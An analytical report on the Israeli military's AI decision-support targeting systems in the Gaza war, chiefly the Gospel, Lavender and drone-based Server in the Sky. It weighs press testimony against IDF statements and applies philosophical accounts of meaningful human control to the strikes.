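# AI-Assisted Targeting in the Gaza War: Whose Reasons the Strikes Followed

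## The war, the chain of targeting decisions and what human control requires

During the Gaza war, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software to help choose buildings and people to attack. The two programs that drew the most attention were the Gospel, which nominates buildings, and Lavender, which reportedly scores people as suspected fighters. The IDF maintains that human analysts identify every target. Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists anonymously said that officers routinely approved nominations within seconds, and that senior commanders had already set how many civilians a strike could kill. Both accounts include a human step between the software's output and the strike, but they differ on how much that person's judgment mattered and on who else's judgment did.

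The war began on 7 October 2023, when fighters of Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed the Gaza Strip, and of the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad attacked southern Israel. +972 Magazine (2024), the Israeli outlet that published the main investigation of Lavender, reported that about 1,200 people were killed and 240 abducted. Israel responded with an air and ground campaign in Gaza, which had some 2.3 million inhabitants. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites IDF figures showing that Israeli forces attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or nearly 430 a day. By mid-December the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). In early April 2024, when the reports on Lavender appeared, the American news site Common Dreams reported that at least 32,975 Palestinians had been killed.

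The Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or estimates effects while a person formally decides whether to strike. An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) classes both Israeli programs as decision support, as do Nadibaidze and colleagues, who sort such software by whether it describes, predicts or recommends a course of action. Depth of Wisdom, which the IDF used to map Hamas's tunnels in 2021, is descriptive, while software that estimates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group is predictive. Nadibaidze and colleagues also distrust the word "support", because it assumes that the software strengthens the person's judgment, and in some uses the software appears to weaken it.

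Years of United Nations talks concentrated on weapons that fire by themselves. A program that only recommends targets seems to fall outside that concern because a person still has to approve them, but that person may give the decision more or less thought.

### From data to strike

Nadibaidze and colleagues describe targeting in general as a cycle in which staff designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets. Software can be used at any of these points. For Gaza, the published accounts support a rougher sequence of six steps, though some strikes may not have followed this order.

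The targeting chain starts with data collection. Israel has gathered surveillance data on Gaza for decades, and according to press reports from 2021, the IDF trained its software on material that included intercepted signals, imagery and geographical intelligence. Little is publicly known about the data that went into the Gospel or Lavender. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told NPR that other programs gather and classify the raw intelligence before the Gospel makes its recommendations. People also make decisions at this early stage, out of sight, about what to collect and which known fighters the software should learn from.

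The software contributes most at target nomination, the step at which a person or building is proposed as a target. The Gospel proposes structures. Lavender reportedly scores each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. According to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, the army fed Lavender's output into a third program, "Where's Daddy?". That program tracks people already on the list and, according to The Conversation's summary of the same reporting, alerts the military when they return home. It therefore helps determine when and where a strike happens, and so who else is nearby.

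An intelligence officer then reviews the nomination and passes or rejects it. The IDF says that the Gospel makes recommendations to intelligence researchers, and that operational and legal teams examine them further. The anonymous officers described a less thorough process, in which reviewers worked through a checklist for the Gospel's nominations. One source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each of Lavender's, according to an excerpt from the investigation in Longreads (2024).

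Before anyone approves a strike, somebody has to estimate how many civilians it would kill. The Guardian reported that a target's file contained this estimate, and a senior Israeli military source told the paper that an algorithm helped to work out how many people remained in a building. Analysts and software produce the estimate together, so its quality depends on both.

*Stop Saying "AI"* records Israel's claim that a human operator must approve every lethal or destructive action before the coordinates go to the weapon. According to the officers' testimony, however, senior commanders had done part of the approving before any particular target existed, by setting a limit on the expected civilian deaths permitted in a strike on a given class of target. An approving officer could then compare the estimated civilian deaths with that limit, which is a much smaller task than weighing one man's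 military importance against his neighbours' lives.

Aircrews or drone operators carry out the strike using coordinates supplied by others. In an earlier report, +972 Magazine wrote that military personnel review the targets again before each attack but do not need to spend much time on them. Bloomberg reported before the war that the IDF also used software at this stage, a program called Fire Factory that calculated munition loads, assigned targets to aircraft and drones, and proposed a schedule.

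"A human in the loop" could therefore mean the reviewing officer, the analyst with the casualty estimate, the commander who wrote the limit, or the pilot. They had different information and reasons, and a strike could follow one person's reasons but not another's.

### One strike, five levels of reasons

In a hypothetical case, software has nominated a man whom the file lists as a member of a rocket team. At eleven at night, his phone is in a third-floor flat in Gaza City. All the details are invented, including the numbers, but the case illustrates each level of reasons that bear on a decision to strike. The table orders these levels from the judgment closest to the strike to the aims furthest from it.

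| Level | Who typically holds the reason | In the imagined strike |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing officer's judgment | The intelligence officer who checks the nomination | The person in the flat is the man in the file, and the evidence that he fires rockets is good |
| Commander's intent: what a commander wants an operation to achieve | The commander of the operation | The rocket teams in this district must stop firing before infantry enters on Thursday |
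| Rules of engagement: orders on when, against whom and within what limits to use force | Senior command | Officers may strike a rocket-team member at home if they expect no more than three civilian deaths |
| Law of war, or international humanitarian law | States, through treaties and custom | Attack only fighters and military objectives, cause no civilian harm that is excessive against the military gain, and take feasible precautions |
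| The state's aims | The government | Destroy Hamas's armed wing and free the hostages |

The five levels favour the same decision in easy cases but conflict in harder ones. Suppose it is eleven at night and a strike is expected to kill two civilians, which is within the limit. The officer knows that the target drives alone to a warehouse every morning at six. The rules of engagement permit the strike now, but the duty to take precautions gives a strong reason to wait seven hours. If the bomb falls at eleven, the strike has followed the order rather than the legal reason to wait, even if nobody in the room intended to set the law aside.

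### Control as responsiveness to reasons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In an influential formulation, the British campaign group Article 36 said that people, not computers and their algorithms, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. Many states and scholars liked the phrase, partly because it was unclear what it ruled out. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in terms that lawyers and engineers could use.

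They argue that requiring a person's presence is too weak, because someone in the loop may do no more than press a button by reflex when a light comes on. It is also not enough for the button-press to help cause the outcome, because the person may not understand what the machine can do, or may have no influence over the parts of the process that matter most morally. Criminal law also usually requires more than causation, including knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

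They looked for a stronger notion in the philosophy of free will, particularly in the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose 1998 theory concerns ordinary human actions. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have causes like everything else in nature. On their view, responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two parts.

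The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. This condition fails for an agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs rescuing and agrees that he ought to help, but still cannot go out of the door. The process must also be the agent's own, meaning that she has taken responsibility for it. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot afterwards blame the coin, since she knew it was random and chose to rely on it. By contrast, the behaviour of someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons belong to somebody else.

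Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both parts, responsiveness to reasons and ownership, from single minds to systems of people, software, interfaces and institutions. They called the extended versions tracking and tracing, respectively. They developed the account for autonomous weapons, but they state that it applies equally to automated decision-making with machine learning, so it can also be applied to target nomination.

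**Tracking** requires the behaviour of the whole system, people included, to change when the relevant human reasons change. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose you watch Federer serve for the Wimbledon title, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. Unknown to you, rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Play resumes and Federer does win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know he would win, because you would have believed the same had he lost. To rule out such cases, Nozick asks what you would have believed if the facts had been different.

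Applied to a target, and writing P for "children are present", the requirement on a method of surveillance has two halves:

- If P were false, the method would not report P.
- If P were true, the method would report P.

A method that reports no children because it never looks for them is right about an empty street, but it fails the second half of the test because it would give the same report if children were there. As in the Wimbledon case, a strike that kills a real fighter may still have come from a method that would have picked out his civilian neighbour just as readily, so hits alone do not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error. Someone then noticed that it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

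Tracking requires a system to get the facts right and to respond to the moral reasons of the people who use it, so that it stops when a fact gives them a reason to stop. It does not have to do this perfectly, and probabilistic software can qualify. How much reliability is enough depends on the purpose and is a matter of judgment. The definition also leaves open whose reasons count, so people who accept it can still disagree about that in a particular war.

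The tracing condition requires at least one person involved to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to appreciate that others can rightly hold them responsible for it. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. When many people and machines are involved, responsibility may trace back to a designer or a commander rather than to the operator. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the programmers know the software's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the software, nobody satisfies the condition and a responsibility gap opens.

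On this account, users also have a duty. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system ought to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he may have to do. Designers must make such checks possible. Similarly, a reviewing officer would have to find out what a target nomination is based on and how often nominations of that kind are wrong.

Meaningful control, defined this way, does not make an attack lawful or decent, and finding that a strike was under control often identifies who is to blame for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They hold that the weapon is under her control because it carries out her reasons and she understands what she is doing. This strains the word "relevant" in their definition, since she is acting on the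 wrong reasons. But denying that she has control seems worse, because a commander could then escape the charge of being in control simply by being ruthless enough.

### Near and distant reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, asked how different people's reasons relate to one another, a question that tracking leaves open. They place reasons on a scale according to how closely each influences what a system does. A single turn of the wheel can reflect a driver's intention to steer right, which is a proximal reason, her plan to get home, which is more distal, and traffic law and the values behind it, which are more distal still. The scale draws on the philosophy of action, where Michael Bratman had described how long-range plans constrain later intentions and Joseph Raz had argued that norms also work as reasons.

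A reason's place on the scale depends on time and complexity. Distal reasons generally come earlier and contain simpler ones as parts, just as going home consists of many turns and lane changes. The order of the reasons matters, as does the fact that distal reasons affect behaviour only through nearer ones. Clock time on its own does not matter, so somebody on Earth who wants a Mars rover to steer away from a crater has a proximal reason even though the rover responds some 14 minutes later.

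Their example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The car tracked the driver's proximal reasons in the sense that it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it could not respond to his more distal reason of wanting to arrive safely, because it did not register the lorry and did not slow down and pull over when he ignored its warnings. The driver therefore lacked meaningful control even though the brake pedal worked. By the same reasoning, a working "reject" button is not enough to give an officer meaningful control.

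The scale also lends some support to delegation, because people far from the controls can exercise control if the system responds to their reasons. A train passenger, for example, gets where she planned to go without steering. In one of the paper's invented stories, a man called John tries to drive past a road accident because he is tired. His car overrides him, pulls over and tells him to help, since the law obliges him to. The car has tracked the legislature's reasons over John's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a rule for such a machine, under which it acts on the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. They present this as one policy among several and say that a society might prefer to give individuals more room. They conclude more generally that more human intervention does not always bring more meaningful control, and that better automation can sometimes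 bring more.

They built the scale for cars. This report extends it to Gaza, without their endorsement, by treating the five levels in the table as points along it. Both sides of the argument can use the scale. A defender of the Israeli procedure can say that a 20-second review matters little if the strikes faithfully carried out lawful orders, since commanders and lawmakers can control a process from a distance. A critic can reply that distal reasons affect a strike only if someone or something closer to it acts on them. A legal duty to tell fighters from civilians affects a strike on a particular flat only if a person or a program checks who is in it. The designers of John's car had built the duty to rescue into the machine. Whether anyone had done the equivalent for the duties of the law of war is a question of fact, and we can't settle it by pointing to the presence of officers or the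 existence of the law.

### The what-if test

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that people have meaningful control over a system to the extent that its behaviour co-varies with their reasoning. Co-variation depends partly on cases that never occurred, so we can use Nozick's conditionals to test for it by changing one reason, holding the rest fixed, and asking whether the strike would still have happened. The strike did not depend on a reason for it if removing that reason makes no difference. Similarly, if adding a strong reason against the strike makes no difference, then regardless of what the manual said, the process did not respond to that reason.

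In a variation on the Gaza City case, the man lent his phone that afternoon to his brother, who belongs to no armed group, and the brother is in the flat instead. The software's score, the commander's intent, the limit of three civilian deaths and the law are all unchanged. But the reviewing officer now has a decisive reason to reject the nomination, if he can find out that the brother has the phone.

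Suppose first that the officer reviews the nomination as the source quoted above described, taking about 20 seconds to check that the target is male. The brother is male, so the officer approves the nomination and the bomb falls. The process has failed to track the most basic reason a reviewer could have, that the target should be the right man. It does track some reasons, since the same check would probably have stopped the strike if a sister had borrowed the phone and her voice had been on the line. Suppose instead that the officer compares the evening's intercepted call with an older recording and hears a stranger. He rejects the nomination, and his reason has changed the outcome even though the software is the same in both cases.

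The example also shows that a single change can matter at several levels. The brother is a civilian, so the strike that kills him in mistake for a fighter tracks neither the law of war nor the officer's judgment. The process can fail in two ways that need different remedies. The fact may never reach anyone, which resembles the classifier's problem with the snow. Or someone may learn it and find that it changes nothing, because the order stands or there is a quota to meet, which is closer to the case of the agoraphobic at his door.

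The test can mislead when two reasons are each enough to justify a strike. If a drone had also filmed the man loading a launcher, the strike would have gone ahead without his place on the list, but that would not show that the list had no influence. In such cases, the test should remove both reasons together. The test is also hard to apply when one reason cannot change alone. A commander who no longer wants the rocket teams destroyed by Thursday, for example, will probably rewrite the rules of engagement too. Finally, testing a single strike reveals little about a process that handles thousands, since tracking requires the right response across a broad range of circumstances and allows for some failures.

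Nobody can rerun a war, so the nearest substitute is to compare strikes before and after commanders changed an order or a procedure while much else continued. The officers' accounts include such changes. Drawing on them, Fortune (2024) reported that the army's earlier practice was stricter. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe that practice as laborious, with staff verifying that a proposed human target was a senior operative and cross-checking his private address. Such comparisons are suggestive but are not clean experiments, because the intensity of the fighting, the political pressure and the range of targets all changed together after 7 October.

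### What the evidence can bear

Most of what the public knows about these programs comes from reporting by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, as Nadibaidze and colleagues point out. The Lavender investigation, by the journalist Yuval Abraham, relies on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, identified only by initials. Abraham, quoted in Common Dreams, said they had served in this war and had "first-hand involvement" in using AI to generate targets. Fortune notes that +972 shared the accounts with the Guardian, which published its own story the same day, so both stories rely on the same six officers. Much of the later commentary by lawyers, academics and human rights groups also relies on these accounts, and it adds analysis but very little independent confirmation.

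Six insiders can credibly describe what they did at their desks, how long it took and what their superiors told them. Several described conduct that reflects badly on themselves, which makes them more credible. They are much weaker witnesses to how the software worked internally or what commanders and legal advisers discussed without them. Outsiders also can't tell how typical they were. Anonymity protects them, but it prevents anyone from checking whether they served in the same unit or the same weeks, or shared a grievance. Nadibaidze and colleagues, who could not verify the accounts independently, warn against definitive statements about the exact technology or the precise stage at which it played a role. That caution seems right for the technology, but the testimony deserves more weight on how the officers conducted reviews, because they were describing their own work.

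The IDF disputes this picture. In its response to the Guardian in April 2024, it denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who might be one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, a phrase that The Conversation quotes. In June 2024 the IDF added that the Gospel and Lavender are "merely tools" that help analysts compare sources. Nover notes in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The April response also stated that IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This is good evidence of the rule but poor evidence of how tired officers handled names after reviewing dozens in a shift, which is what the testimony addresses.

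Some of the conflict may therefore be less direct than it looks. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an analyst who thinks the army intended Lavender as an intelligence repository for looking up persons of interest, but that staff may in practice have used it to validate targets. If so, the IDF could be describing the system's design accurately while the officers accurately describe how it was used. The two accounts would still conflict over prediction, because a database that scores people for likely membership of an armed group does predict something. On that point, one side must be wrong or using words oddly.

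Israeli officials had also spoken very differently when they were promoting the technology. They called the fighting of May 2021 the first AI war, a claim that The Conversation contrasts with the later denial. In December 2023, OPB reported, the military said that it was using AI to select many targets in real time and that the Gospel had helped it identify enemy combatants rapidly. This is hard to reconcile with its statement four months later. A military has reason to exaggerate what its software does when promoting its modernisation and to minimise it when accused of war crimes, so an admission that goes against its interest at the time is stronger evidence than either kind of claim.

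Later press investigations have added documents. In 2026 Haaretz reported on internal IDF documents about Server in the Sky, software aboard Hermes drones that detects and classifies targets using the aircraft's own sensors. Such documents can establish that a system existed, what its makers meant it to do and which units received it, without relying on anyone's memory. But these ones concern different software from Lavender, and they cannot show what an operator did with an alert on a given night.

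## The Gospel and the demand for building targets

In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force repeatedly ran out of places to bomb. Senior Hamas officials hid in tunnels at the start of each offensive, and the air force knew of few other sites. Yuval Abraham, the journalist behind the Lavender investigation, told France 24 that this had happened in 2014 and 2021. One of his sources recalled that in 2014 the air force bombed the same places twice because it had no new targets and politicians wanted the pressure on Gaza to continue.

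The IDF set up a targets directorate within its intelligence branch in 2019 to solve this problem, the Guardian reported in December 2023. The directorate's work is secret, but Aviv Kochavi, who led the IDF until January 2023, said it had hundreds of officers and soldiers and was "powered by AI capabilities". One of its programs is the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, developed the program, which won an innovation award in 2020.

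The IDF therefore wanted more targets before it had the Gospel, and it said in a statement that the program helped to "produce targets at a fast pace". This raises the question of what happened when the demand for targets exceeded the supply of buildings worth attacking. It doesn't show that the nominations were bad, because an air force can also run short of targets when its analysts are slow to find real military sites, and faster software would then be a sensible remedy.

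### What goes in and what comes out

The IDF has not disclosed what data the Gospel uses, so outside accounts are informed guesses about what such a program would need. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a group that promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States, told NPR that it probably draws on phone messages, satellite imagery, drone footage and seismic sensors. Experts who spoke to the Guardian gave a similar list and added the movements and habits of individuals and groups.

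Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, describes how software of this kind generally works in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI in July 2024. Aircraft watch Gaza almost constantly because the armed groups there have no real air defences. The aircraft collect more video, radar and phone data than staff could sort by hand. Some programs pick out items that may matter, such as a vehicle movement or a rocket launch. More specialised models then look for particular weapons, faces or voices and attach a probability to each match. Somebody has to choose the probability above which a match counts as a target, and a lower threshold produces more targets and more mistakes. Nobody outside the IDF can confirm that the Gospel works this way.

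Accounts differ on what the Gospel recommends. Tal Mimran, the Hebrew University lecturer, listed individual fighters, rocket launchers and command posts, and press reports from 2021 mention both moving and static targets. *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) describes a narrower role, in which the Gospel covered fixed targets such as buildings and Lavender covered people. This narrower description fits what the intelligence officers said about the present war. Once an analyst has approved a target, the directorate can send it to the air force, the navy or ground commanders, who receive it through an app called Pillar of Fire.

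The IDF has not disclosed much of what an outsider would need to judge the Gospel, including the type of algorithm it uses, whether analysts see the evidence behind a recommendation, how often they reject one, and how often the program is wrong.

### Counting the targets

The best-known production figures come from Israeli officials, and most of them do not describe the Gospel alone.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
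|---|---|---|
| About 50 a year | Targets produced in Gaza in earlier years | Kochavi, in an interview published before the war |
| 100 a day, half of them attacked | Output of the targets directorate in the 11-day war of May 2021 | Kochavi, in the same interview |
| About 200 | Targets from the Gospel in May 2021 | Press reports cited by NPR, December 2023 |
| 1,500 | All targets struck in Gaza in May 2021 | IDF figure cited by NPR, December 2023 |
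| More than 12,000 | Targets the directorate had identified by early November 2023 | IDF figure cited by the Guardian, December 2023 |
| More than 22,000 | All targets struck in Gaza from 7 October to mid-December 2023 | IDF figure cited by NPR, December 2023 |

When Kochavi said "this machine" produced 100 targets a day, he meant the directorate with all its people and programs, though commentators often attribute the figure to the Gospel. At that rate the directorate would have produced 1,100 targets in 11 days, while the press credited the Gospel with 200. If both figures are right, the Gospel supplied less than a fifth of the directorate's output in 2021 and about 13% of the targets struck. Its share may have been much larger by late 2023, but NPR could not establish how many targets AI was then generating.

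Mimran estimated in an NPR interview that a group of 20 intelligence officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel could produce 200 in 10 to 12 days. That is 60 to 120 days of one officer's time per target. At that pace, producing 100 targets a day would take at least 6,000 officers, and the directorate had hundreds. Either the software was doing most of the work that officers used to do, or the officers were accepting targets with much less work behind them, or both. We can't tell from the totals alone how much each contributed.

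### The discarded examples

The IDF carried out one of its first trials of the Gospel during the May 2021 war. JINSA's after-action report on the war found a flaw in the program's training data. The data included plenty of examples of targets but lacked examples of things that analysts had examined and decided were not targets, because the IDF had not kept them.

A classifier is a program that learns to sort cases into classes, in this instance targets and everything else. To do so it has to learn which features separate the classes, and examples from one class show only what its own members have in common. Suppose a district has 10,000 buildings, 100 of which hide weapons. Analysts have noticed that 90 of those 100 receive lorries at night and have a guard on the door. How much this pattern reveals depends on how many innocent buildings share it:

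- If 1 in 100 of the other 9,900 buildings shares it, the program flags 189 buildings, and 90 of them, or 48%, hide weapons.
- If 1 in 10 shares it, the program flags 1,080 buildings, and the same 90 are only 8% of them.

The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a flagged building is a target:

odds = (share of targets with the pattern ÷ share of other buildings with the pattern) × (number of targets ÷ number of other buildings)

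Examples of targets supply only the first of these four quantities. A developer with only these examples can't tell whether the program is right half the time or one time in twelve.

Developers can partly get round this by treating a random sample of buildings as non-targets. Most of that sample will be ordinary houses, so the program learns to tell a weapons store from a house. It will still struggle with a bakery that takes deliveries at night and employs a guard. The nominations analysts discarded would have been the most useful training examples, since each had looked enough like a target for somebody to investigate.

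On Nozick's account, the program tracks whether a building is a military site only if it would flag the building if it were one and would not flag it if it were not. Examples of real targets help to show that the first condition holds, but they provide very little evidence about the second, which matters more for the people in the building.

Misztal told NPR in 2023 that he hoped the IDF had since corrected the problem. No public evidence shows whether it did. Sylvia, in the RUSI commentary, found no indication that the IDF corrected its models during operational use, and he warned that without such feedback a model would repeat its errors and might get worse. Reviewing officers could supply the missing examples, since every well-founded rejection records something that looked like a target but wasn't. An officer who approves almost every target supplies very few of these examples, and any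 targets he approves wrongly are recorded as confirmed.

### Towers, tunnels and homes

On 30 November 2023, +972 Magazine published a report that drew on current and former Israeli intelligence officers and divided the targets in Gaza into four classes. Tactical targets included armed cells, rocket launchers, weapons stores and observation posts. Underground targets were mainly tunnels, and attacks on them could bring down the houses above. The third class was the homes of suspected operatives. The fourth, which the officers called "power targets", consisted of high-rises and residential towers in the middle of cities, and public buildings such as banks, universities and government offices.

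Sources who had worked on power targets in previous wars told the magazine that the file usually contained some link to Hamas, such as an office on one floor. They said the main purpose of destroying the building was to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. According to IDF figures the magazine cited, about half of the targets struck in the first five days of the war (1,329 of 2,687) were power targets.

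The magazine did not establish how many of those towers the Gospel had recommended. Multiple sources told the magazine and its partner Local Call that the program recommended targets such as the private homes of suspected operatives, so its link to those targets is better supported. The officers' description of power targets is therefore stronger evidence of what the IDF wanted from its target bank than of what the Gospel put into it.

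The IDF replied that it attacks military targets, not civilians, and that Hamas places its fighters and equipment among the population and fights from civilian buildings. The IDF had claimed in a post on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel enabled precise attacks on Hamas infrastructure with "minimal harm to those not involved". The head of the air force, however, had said of the early bombing that his forces struck only military targets but were "not being surgical".

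Precision also doesn't guarantee discrimination. In the RUSI commentary, Sylvia describes a precise munition as one likely to hit what its operator aims at, and a discriminate strike as one that hits only the intended target. A 2,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit can hit the right building and still kill people across a wide area around it. A precise munition is also likely to hit a target that was nominated by mistake.

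### Military value or the demand for more

The what-if test can be applied to the nomination of buildings by changing a building's military value while keeping the demand for targets the same. If a site that analysts had listed as a launch position had no rocket launcher, the reason for nominating it would be gone. Apart from the program's unknown error rate, the published accounts give no reason to doubt that tactical targets depended on such facts.

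If the sources are right that the file on a power target nearly always recorded some link to Hamas, a tower with no such link would probably have stayed off the list. But a single rented office would have been enough to put it there, just as a major headquarters would. The process depended much more on whether a link existed than on how important it was, although any justification for bringing down a whole tower would have to rest on the link's importance.

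The rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day looks like strong evidence that output followed demand, since the number of military sites in Gaza cannot have grown 700-fold. A defender of the directorate could reasonably answer that the sites were already there and the old staff had been too few to find them. On that view, the software let the directorate find more of them, and each nomination still depended on the building itself.

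The kind of target the IDF added is more informative than the number. An official who had worked on earlier Gaza operations told the Guardian that the IDF had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members, and that he believed it now attacked the homes of suspected operatives of any rank. The IDF would not have needed to lower its standard if staff had merely become better at finding valuable sites. Intelligence officers also told the Guardian that commanders demanded a constant supply of new targets. In 2014, before the software made new targets plentiful, the air force kept bombing after it had run out of fresh ones, according to Abraham's source, so even then the bombing did not depend on finding new military sites.

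However, Kochavi said that the IDF attacked only half of the targets produced each day in May 2021, so a person or a system was selecting among them. He did not explain whether the other half failed a test of military value or whether there were just too few aircraft to attack them.

The evidence best supports the view that nominations depended on both the facts about a building and the demand for targets. A building usually needed some connection to an armed group before anyone nominated it, but the demand for targets determined how weak that connection could be and how many buildings went on the list. That demand came from commanders and, behind them, from a government that wanted to keep up the pressure. Even if the software had scored every building accurately, the result would have been the same, because people decide how far down the ranking to go.

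### The purpose given to the tools

Sylvia reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He argues in the RUSI commentary that the same software could have made targeting more careful, because analysts with more processing power can check one source against another, build a fuller picture of each target and compare the likely harm to civilians from different bombs and times of attack. He argues that the IDF instead used the tools to expand and speed up its targeting, and concludes that humans alone are to blame for any failures of accuracy or discrimination.

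The IDF has not opened its systems to outsiders, and he describes the facts in +972 Magazine's reporting as contentious. He also notes that targeting procedures apparently varied between commanders and sectors. His main evidence is the number of strikes, along with reports that human checks lasted less than a minute and the lack of any sign that the IDF learned from its mistakes. The number of strikes is good evidence of speed but weaker evidence of poor accuracy, because a large stock of well-researched targets would also allow a fast campaign, at least for the first few weeks.

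The claim about purpose fits the history of the directorate well, since the IDF created it because it was short of targets. Blaming human choices alone is harder to defend, because the missing negative examples would have produced bad nominations even for a commander who cared only about accuracy. Sylvia could correctly answer that people chose to discard those examples, but every defect in a program can be traced to someone's choice in that sense. It is more useful to ask who made the choice, because a commander can correct a bad purpose by changing an order but cannot repair a biased training set that way.

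The tool also affected how far the military could pursue its purpose. In 2014, when the air force wanted to continue bombing, it had to hit the same places again. A decade later, the directorate's programs let it fill a list with new addresses. Abraham argued on France 24 that automation lets a government continue a war for longer, including for political reasons. Sylvia moves partly towards this view in his 2025 article, writing that models absorb the biases of the military that trains them and can make its existing practices worse. The shortage of analysts had unintentionally limited the bombing, and the software removed that limit without anyone having to decide to remove it.

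### Server in the Sky

The Gospel finds targets in intelligence that others have gathered and lists them for the air force to use later. Server in the Sky, drone software that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported on in June 2026, finds targets from the air as events happen. Omer Benjakob's report drew on internal documents, conversations with officials and defence contractors, and soldiers' testimony to the Israeli veterans' group Breaking the Silence. *Comment les drones israéliens génèrent des cibles au-dessus de Gaza* (Benjakob, 2026) gives the account in French.

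The program runs on a computer aboard the Hermes 450 and Hermes 900, drones that the Israeli company Elbit makes for surveillance and attack. Once it detects and classifies a possible target, it tracks the target or passes it to a command centre, pilots or ground troops. If cloud blocks one drone's view, the system transfers the task to another. According to the documents, the fleet's flying hours rose fivefold in the first months after 7 October.

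Some of the drones also carry a set of ten cameras that can film 80 square kilometres at once, about a quarter of the Gaza Strip. Analysts can play the recording backwards to find where a person or vehicle came from. Benjakob reports that in the documents, the IDF called this surveillance system particularly effective at generating targets and intelligence.

The Gospel nominates a building based on its recorded connection to an armed group, which may be days or years old. An analyst can in principle take time over the nomination, because the building won't move. Server in the Sky starts from a live drone picture, often of areas near the Israeli troops the drones were there to protect. That picture can show that a fighter has left or a family has just arrived, which an old file can't, but it gives little background about who someone is, and a moving target leaves less time to find out. Sylvia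 observes in the RUSI commentary that rules of engagement are often looser for such strikes, with less time to estimate civilian deaths, and that the IDF apparently turned to them as it used up its prepared targets.

Each method can also contribute to the other. If analysts use the recording to trace a gunman seen from the air back to the house he came from, that house becomes a fixed target of the kind the Gospel nominates.

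It is unclear how much the onboard software decides by itself. *Israel’s AI drones hoover up info to prioritise which Palestinians to kill* (Glenton, 2026) quotes an English passage from Haaretz that describes the algorithm as "deciding whether to track them or pass them on". That is a decision about where to send information, and a person may still decide whether to fire. Benjakob writes that a human is clearly in the loop and that the documents place the program among wider decision-support systems. *המסמכים נחשפים* (כיכר השבת, 2026), a summary by the Hebrew news site Kikar HaShabbat, includes the IDF's reply that it uses AI only as an aid and that every strike requires an individual human assessment in line with international law. Elbit and the defence ministry declined to comment.

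## Lavender and the scoring of people as suspected fighters

Before October 2023, the Israeli army used the term "human target" for a senior commander whom it was prepared to kill at home, even with civilians nearby. In *Lavender*, Abraham (2024) reports that the list of human targets held only a few dozen names, so intelligence staff could investigate each man by hand. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of the armed wing as a human target, whatever his rank, and the list grew to tens of thousands.

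A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely followed junior members before the war and did not know who they were. As with the Gospel's buildings, the demand for targets came first. Commanders had approved attacks on a much larger class of people than their files could identify, and they used Lavender to supply the missing names.

Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, had described a machine of this kind in a book he published under the initials Y.S. in 2021. According to Abraham, Sariel wanted software to remove a human bottleneck in both finding new targets and deciding whether to approve them.

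### From surveillance data to a score

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender uses information that Israel's mass surveillance has collected about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. They said its developers gave it the records of people whom the army already regarded as Hamas or Islamic Jihad operatives, and the program identified the features those people shared. It then searched for the same features in the rest of the population and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Someone with several incriminating features scored highly and so "automatically becomes a potential target for assassination", in the English wording quoted by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

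Someone has to choose the cut-off score at which a person is nominated as a potential target. In a 2024 question-and-answer document on Israel's digital tools, Human Rights Watch concluded from press reports that military officers set it. At its peak, the system listed 37,000 people as potential targets. Nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

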